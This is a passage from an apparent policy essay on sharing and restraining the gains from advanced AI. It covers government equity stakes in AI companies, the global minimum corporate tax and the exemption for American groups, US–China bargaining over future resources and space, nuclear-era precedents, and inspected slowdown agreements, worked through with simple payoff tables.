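A government that owns part of a company gains when the company grows, and may be reluctant to restrain it. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) makes this point about even a 2 per cent stake, which would be worth $60 billion in a company worth $3 trillion. But the US government already takes 21 per cent of corporate profits in tax. If a safety rule cost a company 100 in profit, the government would lose 21 in tax without owning any shares. With a 5 per cent stake it would lose about 25, and with 50 per cent about 61. A small stake therefore adds little to the existing conflict of interest, but a 50 per cent stake nearly triples the government's loss. Shares may still influence officials more than these figures suggest, because the share price falls on the day they announce a rule.

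Sanders, by contrast, expects public shareholders to use their votes to make the companies more careful. The commissioners could do so, but they would also know that a 10 per cent fall in the fund's value would cost every American about $100 a year.

Another worry is that companies give shares to buy favours. OpenAI's offer became public days after the government delayed one of the company's models. On the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, one speaker suggested that Altman might want to befriend the president or win government contracts. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) argues that AI companies may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit.

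The contribution game gives some support to this suspicion. A firm that gives alone loses 6, so a firm that cares only about its own return would do so only if it expected more than 6 in benefits that its rivals won't share, such as friendlier regulators. This doesn't prove OpenAI's motives, since its leaders may value the public's gain for its own sake or hope to set an example. Equal stakes from every company, in a fund kept apart from the officials who regulate AI, would reduce the opportunity for favours. But a voluntary scheme can't ensure equal stakes, and a government that punished companies for staying out would be imposing a levy without the safeguards of a tax law.

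The shares may also lose their value. Futurism objects that OpenAI's fund would tie people's welfare to the technology industry's booms and busts. Sanders's office replies that the companies would bear any losses, not the federal government. Taxpayers would not have paid for the shares, but the public would own half of the companies and so share in any fall in their value. If AI shares dropped by 60 per cent, the yearly payment of $1,030 would drop to about $410. By contrast, the government's 9.9 per cent stake in the chipmaker Intel, taken in August 2025, rose in value by nearly 400 per cent within a year, according to Axios, though chip shares in general had soared too. A fund could protect people by gradually selling AI shares and buying others, as OpenAI's plan for a mixture of investments allows, but it would then miss part of the windfall if AI companies became as profitable as their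 owners hope.

People outside the United States would get nothing from any of these funds, although many of them use American AI and some will lose work to it. Anthropic describes its principles as global, but its detailed proposals are for Americans. An observer quoted by GMA Network expects other governments to demand shares of their own in return for letting American companies sell in their markets. If ten countries each obtained newly issued shares equal to 5 per cent of a company, its original owners would keep about 60 per cent. Large markets such as the European Union could perhaps insist on this, but a small, poor country would struggle to, because a company could decline to operate there.

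### Countries that undercut one another

Governments usually claim a share of profits through tax instead, and they compete with one another for those profits. Suppose a company has 100 of profit that it can report in either country X or country Y, and both countries want to tax it. The company reports all of it where the rate is lower, or half in each country if the rates are equal.

| | Y taxes at 25% | Y taxes at 20% |
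|---|---|---|
| **X taxes at 25%** | X 12.5, Y 12.5 | X 0, Y 20 |
| **X taxes at 20%** | X 20, Y 0 | X 10, Y 10 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, with T at 20, R at 12.5, P at 10 and S at 0. The undercutting does not end at 20 per cent, because X could then cut its rate to 15 per cent and collect 15 instead of 10. In reality, rates do not fall to zero, because factories, staff and customers keep much of the profit in place. But Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman calculate in *The Missing Profits of Nations* that the global average corporate tax rate fell from 49 per cent in 1985 to 24 per cent in 2018.

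In 2021, more than 130 countries and territories agreed on a remedy, a minimum tax of 15 per cent on multinational groups with yearly revenue of at least €750 million. If a group pays less than that in some country, governments can collect the difference through a top-up tax. The low-tax country has the first right to collect it. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can, and if neither does, other countries where the group operates can.

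Suppose X and Y both charge 15 per cent, so each collects 7.5. If X cuts its rate to 10 per cent, it collects only 5 on its half of the profit, and another country takes the other 2.5. The company still pays 15 in total, so it has no reason to move anything. Countries can still gain by undercutting each other between 25 and 15 per cent, so the floor limits the competition without ending it.

The minimum tax avoids the main weakness of the assurance contract because it does not need every country to sign. Countries that join can collect the tax that outsiders leave uncollected, so a low-tax country is better off charging the full 15 per cent itself than letting another country collect the difference. Ireland, long known for its 12.5 per cent rate, introduced its own top-up tax in 2024. Bermuda, which previously had no corporate income tax, began charging large groups 15 per cent in 2025.

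An exception to the top-up tax lets a group first exclude an amount of profit based on its wages and physical assets in the country. For assets, the amount is 7.4 per cent of their value in 2026, falling to 5 per cent by 2033. A data centre valued at $10 billion would therefore protect $740 million of profit from the tax in 2026. This means countries can still use low taxes to compete for data centres, even though they gain little by competing for profit booked there without staff or physical assets.

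### The exemption for American groups

The agreement's designers had a way to deal with small tax havens that stayed out, but not with a refusal by the United States. In 2025, Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that used the minimum tax rules against American companies. The G7 governments agreed in June to exempt American companies, and Congress dropped the proposed tax. In January 2026, the wider group of countries adopted a "side-by-side" arrangement to put the exemption into effect.

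Other countries can no longer collect top-up tax from a group with an American parent on profits it earns outside their borders. A low-tax country can still charge such a group a top-up on profits earned within its borders. The United States applies its own minimum tax to the foreign profits of American companies. This minimum is based on the average tax a company pays abroad, whereas the international minimum is calculated separately for each country.

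If an American AI company earns 100 in a country with a 25 per cent tax and another 100 in a country that charges 5 per cent and has no top-up tax, it pays 30 on a total of 200, an average of 15 per cent. Under the international rules, another government would collect a further 10 on the lightly taxed profit. Under the side-by-side arrangement, no other government can collect that 10. The United States adds nothing either, because its own minimum generally takes effect only when the average falls below about 14 per cent, and the high tax in the first country keeps the average above that.

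So the low-tax country has a reason to undercut again. If it raised its rate to 15 per cent, it would collect more on each dollar but would no longer attract American companies. If those companies moved all their profits there at the lower rate, their average tax rate would fall below 14 per cent, and American tax would begin to make up the difference.

The arrangement also protects profits that American groups earn at home. Research credits and other reliefs can push a company's US tax below 15 per cent, and the original rules would have let other countries collect the shortfall. Most of the leading AI developers outside China are American, so the exemption covers much of the income that a global tax on AI profits would target. Its defenders point out that American companies already face a different minimum tax, and that the agreement might have collapsed if the largest economy had fought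 it. The participating countries plan to review the effects by 2029.

### How much profit moves

Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimate in *Global profit shifting, 1975–2019* that multinational companies moved about $1 trillion of profit into tax havens in 2019. That was 37 per cent of the profits they earned outside their home countries, up from less than 2 per cent in the 1970s. Governments lost about a tenth of their corporate tax revenue as a result. The true figures may be lower. Jennifer Blouin and Leslie Robinson have shown that some American statistics count the same income twice as it passes between subsidiaries, which exaggerates how much ends up in havens.

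American companies have faced a minimum tax on foreign profits since 2018, so their behaviour gives some indication of how well it will restrain the exempted groups. Javier Garcia-Bernardo, Petr Janský and Zucman found that US multinationals booked about half of their foreign profits in tax havens in both 2015 and 2020. The share of their total profits booked abroad fell by 3 to 5 percentage points, mainly because a few large companies moved intellectual property back to the United States. That effect is modest, although the minimum rate was lower then than it is now.

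The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which hosts the negotiations, estimated in 2024 that the international tax would raise $155 billion to $192 billion a year and reduce the amount of profit taxed below 15 per cent by about 80 per cent. Those estimates came before the exemption for American groups.

AI profits may be unusually easy to move between countries. An oil company has to report much of its profit where it drills, but an AI company can sell the rights to a model to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and then pay the subsidiary for using it. If customers in France paid €100 for a service and the French branch owed €80 in licence fees, at most €20 would be left for France to tax as profit. Tax authorities can challenge the price of such deals, but they have little to compare it with because companies rarely sell their best models to outsiders. There is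 no good estimate yet of how much AI profit moves this way, and several leading developers have had little or no profit to move.

### Taxing AI in particular

A tax on something other than profit might be harder to avoid. Anthropic lists computing power, revenue and tokens (the small units of text that models process) as possible bases for a special levy on AI. Computing power is easy to measure at the data centre, but a developer can avoid the tax by building its next data centre in another country. A tax on sales to local customers, whether measured by revenue or tokens, is harder to escape because customers do not move abroad to avoid it.

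Such taxes have other faults. A 3 per cent tax on revenue takes 30 per cent of a company's profit if its profit margin is 10 per cent, and a company that makes a loss still has to pay it. The companies would probably pass part of the cost on to their users. A fixed charge per token would also grow relative to the price as tokens became cheaper. A charge that added 10 per cent to today's price would equal the price itself once the price had fallen by 90 per cent.

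The US government may need a new source of revenue in any case. Anthropic, citing the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, warns that US tax revenue would fall behind economic growth if income shifted from workers to owners of capital, because the United States taxes wages more heavily than capital. Korinek and Lockwood favour relying mainly on consumption taxes at first. They see a stronger case for taxing AI systems directly later, if autonomous systems come to use a large part of what the economy produces and human consumption becomes too small a tax base.

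Governments collect consumption taxes where people buy things, so these taxes can raise money from AI wherever the developer reports its profit. But ordinary consumption taxes fall on all sellers alike, and a tax aimed at large technology companies tends to provoke their home country. Britain charges a 2 per cent tax on the revenue that large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces earn from British users. Canada planned a similar tax at 3 per cent. In June 2025, President Trump broke off trade talks over it, and Canada cancelled the tax the day before the first payments were due.

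## Agreements between states on dividing future power and resources

A government can tax the profits from AI only after a company has earned them, and a country with few customers can tax very little. States could instead agree in advance on who will get what, while none of them knows which will gain the most. Fire insurance works on the same principle, since insurers will cover a house only before it burns.

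### A sure part or a gamble for everything

Forethought applies this reasoning to the United States and China, assuming that one of them will otherwise end up with nearly everything. If both prefer a guaranteed share to a gamble for the whole, some division would suit them both, but the winner has no reason to accept it once they know who has won.

Suppose the prize is 100, and the leader has a 70 per cent chance of taking it all and leaving the rival with nothing. Each side values an amount by its square root, so four times as much is only twice as good. The whole prize is worth 10 to whoever gets it, so the gamble is worth an average of 7 to the leader and 3 to the rival. A guaranteed share of 49 is also worth 7, and a guaranteed share of 9 is also worth 3, so both sides would accept any split that gives the leader between 49 and 91.

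| Leader's chance of taking everything | Leader accepts at least | Rival accepts at least | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 70% | 49 | 9 | 42 |
| 90% | 81 | 1 | 18 |
| 99% | 98 | 0.01 | 2 |

In Forethought's own example, which has larger stakes, the winner gets 10,000 units and the loser gets 1. Each side values every tenfold increase equally. At even odds, each would accept a guaranteed 100 units, or 1 per cent of the total, rather than compete. Both sides prefer an even split to competing unless one side's chance of winning is above about 92 per cent. That threshold is 71 per cent when they value amounts by their square root.

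Waiting reduces the gain from a deal on average, even though the odds may move in the weaker side's favour. Suppose news next year will change the leader's chance of winning from 70 per cent to either 50 or 90, each equally likely. The amount left to bargain over will then be either 50 or 18, an average of 34, compared with 42 today. If the two sides always split the prize according to the odds, they would agree on 70 and 30 today, but on either 50 and 50 or 90 and 10 next year. The leader values that uncertain split the same as a certain 68.5, and the weaker side values it the same as a certain 26. Waiting therefore loses the leader 1.5 and the weaker side 4. Forethought accepts that a leader might still hold out for better terms, but points out that the weaker side could offer it some of what the delay would waste.

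The two sides must also roughly agree on their odds of winning. If each thinks it has a 70 per cent chance, each demands 49 and a deal is just possible. If each thinks it has a 75 per cent chance, their demands add up to more than there is to divide, so no deal is possible.

### Who would prefer the sure part

The gain from insurance depends on how much each side values having more once it already has a lot. The leader's chance is again 70 per cent in this table.

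| How the sides value an amount | Leader needs | Rival needs | Splits that suit both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both by its square root | 49 | 9 | Leader gets 49 to 91 |
| Leader in proportion, rival by its square root | 70 | 9 | Leader gets 70 to 91 |
| Both in proportion | 70 | 30 | Only 70 to 30 |
| Both by its square | 84 | 55 | None |

If each side values resources in proportion to the amount it gets, the only split both would accept leaves them as well off as the gamble would. They can gain only by avoiding the losses from conflict, like the armed rivals in the model of guns and butter. If a contest would use up 20 of a prize of 100, and the leader could expect 56 and the rival 24, both would accept any split that gives the leader between 56 and 76.

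The first row fits a government that mainly wants its people to be healthy and well off, because a country can buy most of that with a fraction of a very large windfall. A government that mainly wants to survive has an even stronger reason to insure. If it needs 20 to defend itself and cares little about anything beyond that, it would much prefer a sure 20 to a 30 per cent chance of 100, but a sure 9 would be useless to it. Such a government would ask for power as well as money.

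The last row describes a government that wants supremacy, for which twice as much is more than twice as good. Two such governments would both choose the gamble, so they are in deadlock. A government that counts every gain by its rival as its own loss wouldn't benefit from insurance either. American officials have often talked publicly about winning, but we can't tell from this how much they would give up for a guaranteed second-best outcome.

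Rulers may want something different from what their countries want. A tiny share of such vast resources would cover a ruler's personal comforts, which favours a deal. But a ruler who expects to lose office after settling for half may prefer to gamble on getting everything, especially if other people would bear most of the loss.

People with moral aims often value each extra unit of resources about equally, because twice the money can save about twice as many lives. They gain little from buying insurance but can sell it to others. In one of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob each expect 100 if the future is rich and 10 if it is poor, with equal odds. Annie values each extra unit equally, while Bob values each tenfold increase equally. If Bob gives Annie 30 in the rich case and she gives him 8 in the poor one, her average rises from 55 to 66. Bob also gains, because he valued his original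 prospects the same as a guaranteed 31.6 and values the new ones the same as a guaranteed 35.5.

Forethought also gives a moral reason for dividing power between states. Someone unsure which values are right should be wary of letting one government's values shape the whole future. With two systems, people can compare them and may be able to leave the worse one. This argument suits outsiders who want a varied future, but it would not persuade a government that was sure of its own values.

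### Signing early, and signing for others

An agreement to divide future power and resources can work as insurance only while states don't know who will come out ahead, but not knowing what the future holds can also lead them to accept bad terms. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums, and a few insiders ended up with much of the wealth. A government that signs away a share of future resources today might understand its value no better than those citizens did.

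Forethought suggests limiting what anyone can commit early, and allowing a later arbiter to cancel deals that were clearly foolish when the parties made them. A limited deal can still provide most of the gain from a full one. Suppose the leader and rival divide only half of the prize, 35 to 15, and still gamble for the other half. The leader values this as much as a guaranteed 67.7 and the rival as much as a guaranteed 26.3, compared with 70 and 30 if they divided everything and 49 and 9 if they divided nothing. Dividing half the prize therefore provides more than four fifths of the gain, because each side has secured the units it needs most, but it still leaves 50 units to race for.

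Agreements can also come up for review. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because nobody knew what the continent's resources would be worth. But if an agreement has a fixed end date, both parties may spend the years before it racing to get stronger, because the stronger party will get better terms at the next negotiation.

A deal between two powers could also leave everyone else with nothing. In the example with 42 left to bargain over, the two could give 20 to the rest of the world and still find splits they both preferred to the gamble, but the insurance argument gives them no reason to do so. To get a share, other countries need something the two powers want, such as supplies for making chips or a signature the agreement can't work without.

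### Resources beyond Earth

The largest possible grab would be in space. Earth catches only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. A Dyson swarm, which is a very large number of solar collectors in orbit around the Sun, could capture much more. In 2013, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg sketched a way to build one, using machines that take material from Mercury and make more machines. In their plan, the mining takes 31 years, and 99 per cent of the material comes in the last four.

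Growth of this kind can turn a short head start into a large lead if capacity doubles many times during the head start. Suppose one country starts building a year before another, and both double their capacity at the same rate until they have used up all the available material. If capacity doubles every year, the first country ends up with two thirds of it. If capacity doubles every month, the first country stays 12 doublings ahead and ends up with more than 99.9 per cent.

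The first to arrive might also be able to keep its lead. It could take the most convenient asteroids, place collectors closer to the Sun so that they shade a rival's, or use its extra energy to threaten latecomers. But a rival with the same technology would see the danger of waiting a year and probably wouldn't wait. The enormous industrial effort needed to get started would also be hard to hide, though telescopes might miss thin collectors on the far side of the Sun. Nobody has built such machines, so estimates of how fast they could multiply are guesses.

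The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which the United States, China and Russia have all joined, bars countries from claiming sovereignty over the Moon, an asteroid or any other part of space by occupying or using it. It bans nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, and military bases on the Moon and other celestial bodies. It also makes each government responsible for what its companies do in space.

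The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 sets no limit on how much sunlight a country may collect, and it does not specify who owns mined material. A 2015 American law lets US citizens own what they extract in space, and the Artemis Accords, a set of principles that the United States launched in 2020, hold that mining is not in itself a claim to territory. The Moon Agreement of 1979 would treat the Moon's resources as the common heritage of mankind, but none of the three main space powers joined it. The 1967 treaty also doesn't ban conventional weapons in orbit, and any member can leave with a year's notice.

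Whether an agreement about space matters depends on what happens on Earth first. Some people expect advanced AI to allow so much economic growth on Earth that one country could outgrow all the others and then decide who may launch, which would settle the contest before anyone mined an asteroid. Others think that a country lagging on Earth could put a larger share of its resources into space and overtake the leader there. The first outcome seems more likely if AI gives one country a long lead, and the second if several countries stay close. An agreement about space is probably easier to reach now than later, since nobody yet has a position there to protect.

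### Money, models and computing power

A treaty dividing the solar system is a long way off, but governments and companies can already share some of the benefits of AI across borders. The options that Dennis and colleagues discuss differ in what they let the recipient do and whether the giver can withdraw them.

| What a country receives | What it can do | Can the giver take it back? |
|---|---|---|
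| Money from profits or taxes | Spend it on whatever it needs most | It can stop future payments |
| Access to a model over the internet | Use the model, within the owner's rules | Yes, at any time |
| A model to download | Run, study and change it | No |
| Computing power in its own territory | Run models and train its own | Only in part, by refusing repairs or new chips |

Money is the most flexible thing to share, and the amounts could matter. OpenAI reportedly offered Americans a 5 per cent stake in the company. If that stake went instead into a fund for the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty, and the fund paid out 5 per cent a year, each person would get about $3 a year. At the same rate, the $7 trillion fund in Senator Sanders's bill would give each of them about $500 a year. Nobody in the American debate has proposed using either fund this way.

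Access to models costs the giver much less, but it is of little use to people without an internet connection or a computer. Dennis and colleagues therefore recommend paying for basic digital infrastructure now, without waiting for a more ambitious agreement. They also warn that powerful countries could use access to coerce weaker ones. A government whose hospitals relied on a foreign model would be reluctant to offend the model's home country.

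Giving other countries computing power comes closest to sharing power, because a country with its own data centres has some independence and can develop its own systems. This is also why leading states are least willing to part with it. Money or access to AI may be enough for a government that wants help with schools and clinics, but neither will satisfy one that fears domination.

### Discoveries in return for restraint

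A state can also persuade a rival to stop racing by sharing knowledge. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a draft paper named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models two states, one ahead of the other. In each period, a state can pay for research, which may produce a discovery and may cause an accident that harms both. Any new discovery at the frontier might be transformative AI, which ends the race, gives the winner a lasting benefit and does the loser lasting harm. A state gets the full value of an ordinary discovery if it alone has it, and half if both states do.

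Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes an ordinary discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, and the laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology without having to develop it. Both suffer fewer accidents because only one is experimenting. If either breaks the pact, they race from then on, as in a grim trigger strategy.

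In one example, research has a 40 per cent chance of producing a discovery each period, and a tenth of the leader's discoveries are transformative, so a leader working alone would take 25 periods on average to make one. An ordinary discovery is worth 0.9 a period, winning is worth 1 a period and losing is worth −4.

| Laggard's distance behind | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 discovery | The laggard races, because it has a good chance of overtaking |
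| 2 discoveries | Both keep to the pact |
| 3 or more | The leader stops sharing, because it has little to fear |

The leader gains 0.45 a period by keeping a discovery to itself. If it lost the race as a result, it would be 5 a period worse off than if it had won. Withholding isn't worth that risk when the laggard is only two steps behind. When Stafford and Trager reduce the penalty for losing from 4 to 1, the leader prefers to stop sharing however far behind the laggard is, so in this case lower stakes make the pact impossible.

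The gap matters less in other versions of the model. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without any pact. If accidents are harmful enough, even a leader far ahead will go on sharing to keep the laggard from experimenting. And if ordinary discoveries are very valuable, both sides race however far apart they are. Nobody can measure the distance between the United States and China in the model's units, so a government can't use the model to judge whether the time for a pact has arrived or passed.

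Paying the laggard in cash rather than sharing discoveries can fail because the leader keeps moving ahead and can stop paying once the laggard is too far behind to be a threat. The laggard foresees this and resumes racing earlier. The leader foresees that too, so the deal fails from the start. Shared discoveries keep the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to honour the pact. This partly solves the commitment problem, but only until the breakthrough. Stafford and Trager also find cases in which cash works and shared discoveries don't.

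This also answers part of the objection that sharing technology arms a rival. The laggard's strength makes the leader keep its word, and the leader stays equally far ahead by sharing only older discoveries. But in the model, shared technology is safe once the leader has tested it. A real government might use it for surveillance or weapons, or fail to protect it from theft. Sharing medical or industrial applications would be less risky than sharing methods for training better models, but it would also do less to keep the laggard in the race, so the leader would have less reason to keep sharing.

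### What happened with nuclear technology

In 1946 the United States proposed a more radical scheme, the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control the dangerous parts of the atomic industry and help countries use nuclear energy peacefully. *International control of powerful technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) concludes that even radical schemes can win broad support when people face a technology this dangerous. The plan still failed, because the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first.

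The American and Soviet draft of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty only barred other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. Those countries objected to being permanently divided from the ones that had them, and several could have built a bomb within a decade. The two superpowers then added promises to share civilian nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager think the case fits their model, because these countries were close enough to a bomb to be worth persuading but not so close that they refused to stop.

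About 40 countries are able to build nuclear weapons and only nine have them, but the treaty isn't the only reason. Many countries relied on an ally's weapons for protection, and those that never wanted a bomb had the least reason to stay out of the treaty. Some studies cited by Stafford and Trager find that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons, though one of these studies also finds that countries in the treaty were less likely to. The political scientist Dane Swango doubts that the treaty was a bargain over technology, because the United States also helped some countries that stayed outside it.

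### Doing without an enforcer

No court can force a great power to hand over part of its gains. Forethought suggests that two powers could grow in step, with each free to retaliate as soon as the other got ahead of the agreed balance. This would work only if each could see what the other was building and neither could win with one sudden move. They might also have to limit their defences. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against nuclear missiles so that both the United States and the Soviet Union remained open to retaliation. It lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew.

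Forethought admits a power might secretly acquire whatever it needed to break away. A joint military force could punish such a move, but whoever captured that force would win everything, unless AI systems that both sides trusted controlled it. The powers could also merge some functions so that neither could manage alone, as European states gradually did with trade and currency. Forethought is more hopeful than not that some combination of measures would work, though its hope rests mostly on untested mechanisms.

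### Official steps in 2025 and 2026

Governments have so far agreed to hold talks, provide training and trade. In July 2025, President Trump ordered a programme to promote exports of complete American AI systems, from chips to applications. The programme spreads access to AI, but it does so by selling to customers and is a way of competing with China.

The United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. At the first dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, participants called for a narrower digital divide and more technical cooperation, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). Later that month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that more than 20 countries had nominated centres for a network to build AI skills, as Global Issues' *Guterres*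 (2026) reports. He also promised recommendations for a Global Fund for AI. Of these measures, the fund would come closest to sharing the gains from AI, but he did not say who would pay for it.

China went furthest in building its own institution. On 16 July 2026, it and 28 other countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. The founding agreement commits the organization to AI that serves all humanity, according to Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). President Xi Jinping's most concrete offer was 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years (China Economic Review, *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026), or 1,000 a year for countries with several billion people.

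The two leading powers took a first step in September 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in Washington to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that they left unclear which incidents would count. The statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical, except that the Americans call the technology "super intelligence". Both governments promise to "exchange views", but neither offers to share power or resources.

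In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the US-China dialogue on AI had begun, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). After Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would restrain how their armed forces use AI, but it would not affect how the two countries divide the gains from it.

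## Agreements to slow down, with inspections and penalties

Governments and companies that cannot agree on how to divide the gains from AI might still agree to pursue them more slowly. In a joint slowdown, each gives up some speed on condition that its rivals do the same. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) calls the ability to hold back "capability restraint". Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, counts it as one of three things that safe development needs, along with better safety methods and good estimates of the risk. Restraint helps mainly by giving developers more time to work on the other two.

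### What inspections do to the payoffs

In RAND's race with gains of 100 and 20, a country gets 60 if both hold back, 66 if it accelerates alone, 50 if both accelerate and 34 if it holds back alone. A promise to hold back doesn't change these numbers. With inspections, however, inspectors might catch a cheat early enough for the honest country to accelerate too, in which case both would get 50.

| Chance of catching a cheat | A lone cheat expects | Its honest rival expects | Confidence needed to comply |
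|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66 | 34 | No amount is enough |
| 30% | 61.2 | 38.8 | No amount is enough |
| 60% | 56.4 | 43.6 | 64% |
| 90% | 51.6 | 48.4 | 16% |

The last column shows how sure a country must be that its rival will comply before complying is its own better choice. Once the chance of detection passes 37.5 per cent, a country no longer does better by cheating on an honest rival, and the dilemma becomes a stag hunt. Inspections also protect the honest side, which loses 16 by trusting a cheat without them, but only 1.6 if they catch nine cheats in ten.

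If a cheat also faced a penalty of 14 when caught, a 20 per cent chance of detection would be enough. False alarms raise the detection rate needed. If inspectors had a 20 per cent chance of wrongly accusing an honest country and restarting the race, compliance would be worth 58 instead of 60, and inspectors would have to catch more than half of all cheats.

### What to limit

Developers could slow down in several ways, each with its own loophole.

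| Limit | What developers could still do | Main loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Size of training runs | Run and sell existing models | Better methods get more from the same computing power |
| Computing power for AI research | Serve customers | Research disguised as work for customers |
| A wait before new models help build the next ones | Use new models for other work | Secret use inside the company |
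| A halt when a model fails a danger test | Develop anything that passes | Dangers that the tests miss |

In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue by the blogger Scott Alexander, a supporter of a pause proposes that the United States and China stop training new AI systems but keep running today's chatbots. That would protect most of the industry's income. But it would leave a large gap if AI systems did much of the research, because running existing models would then help improve the next one. A fixed limit on the computing power used for training would also weaken over time. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, then after three years developers could train a system within the limit that would have needed eight times as much computing power at the start.

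*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable model to improve later ones. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) welcomes this but wants a longer wait and favours a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research.

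Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett designed the version based on danger tests. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, describes how it would work. When a model fails a test, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop developing similar models. They resume once someone has found and fixed the problem. Developers may accept this more readily than an immediate slowdown, because they give up nothing until there is evidence of danger. But the design also gives each developer a reason to prefer tests that its own models will pass.

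### Chips, auditors and whistleblowers

Computing power is the easiest thing for inspectors to count. Training a leading model takes many specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, and the data centres that house them use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. But the same chips can be used to train a model, run experiments or answer customers' questions, so inspectors who only count chips can't tell whether a developer is complying.

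To verify an agreement to slow down, inspectors need access to the work itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators much the same access as its employees, as some banks do with government supervisors. The evaluators would check how a company trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei considers this the key step for verifying any agreement on pace. If companies choose and pay their own evaluators, a strict one may lose business to a lenient one, so it would be safer for a public body or a common fund to pay them.

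Employees may notice violations that evaluators miss. If 100 people knew about a secret project and each had a 2 per cent chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one would report it would be 87 per cent. With ten people, it would be 18 per cent. Legal protection and rewards for whistleblowers would raise these chances, but as AI takes over more of the research, fewer people need to know about each project.

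Verification between states is harder still, because each would have to let foreigners examine some of its most valuable technology.

### When developers punish or reward one another

In the race model by Han and colleagues, a careful company moves at speed 1 and a reckless one at 1.5, but a reckless winner may lose everything to a setback. In their 2021 sequel, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, a careful company can give up some of its speed to slow a reckless rival or help a careful one.

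Suppose two companies run one race after another, each for a prize of 100, so that a company that wins faster collects prizes more often. The table shows average payoffs over the time a careful company needs for one race.

| Chance of a setback | T (reckless alone) | R (both careful) | P (both reckless) | S (careful alone) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 135 | 50 | 67.5 | 0 |
| 50% | 75 | 50 | 37.5 | 0 |

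At 50 per cent the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, and punishment can solve it. Suppose the careful company punishes its reckless rival, cutting its own speed from 1 to 0.8 to cut the rival's from 1.5 to 0.9. The rival still wins, but so slowly that it averages 45, less than the 50 it would get by being careful.

At 10 per cent, the same punishment leaves the reckless company with 81, so it stays reckless and both companies move more slowly. A harsher punishment could force both to be careful, but each would then get 50, compared with 67.5 when both are reckless. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation.

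Rewards avoid that loss. If two careful companies help each other reach a speed of 1.4, each gets 70, which beats mutual recklessness at either level of risk. Each would still be tempted to cheat, because a lone reckless company would get 75 or 135, depending on the risk. To remove that temptation when the risk is 50 per cent, the companies would have to raise each other's speed above 1.5 or combine the reward with a punishment. Rewards therefore work best when the help is effective and takes few resources, while punishment is more useful when the risk is high and a cheat could win a large prize.

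In the model, a setback harms only the reckless company, so regulation that seems excessive there could be worthwhile if an accident would also kill or injure other people. The rewards work by speeding up careful companies, which defeats the purpose of a slowdown. A reward for holding back would have to take another form, such as money or government contracts. Developers have few lawful ways to slow one another down, so governments and chip suppliers would probably have to do most of the punishing.

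In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022), Han and colleagues suggest punishing only companies that promise to be careful and then break their word. Companies that see little danger can decline to sign and continue at full speed. This works well when each company bears its own risk, but if one company's accident could harm everyone, the companies that refuse to sign may be those that most need restraining.

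### Developers outside the agreement

An agreement among the leaders to slow down gives everyone else time to catch up. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, argues that careful companies can take burdensome precautions only while they are ahead, and that a pause would use up their lead and push companies to take bigger risks.

How quickly outsiders catch up with the leaders depends on where the outsiders' progress comes from. Suppose they are 12 months behind, and the leaders slow to half speed. If the outsiders keep their old pace, they catch up in two years. If half of their progress comes from copying the leaders, they slow down too and catch up in four years. The agreement could run until the outsiders came close, and by then the leaders would need to bring them into it or speed up again.

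Anyone can download and alter open-weight models, and their developers cannot take them back, so any test must come before publication. The simplest rule would be to leave open models alone if they are well below the limit set for the leading developers, and to apply the same test to all developers above it. Governments can also restrict who buys the chips needed to reach that limit. Amodei supports export controls for this reason, although controls meant to keep China behind may make it less willing to join an agreement.

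### From the July letter to the November delay

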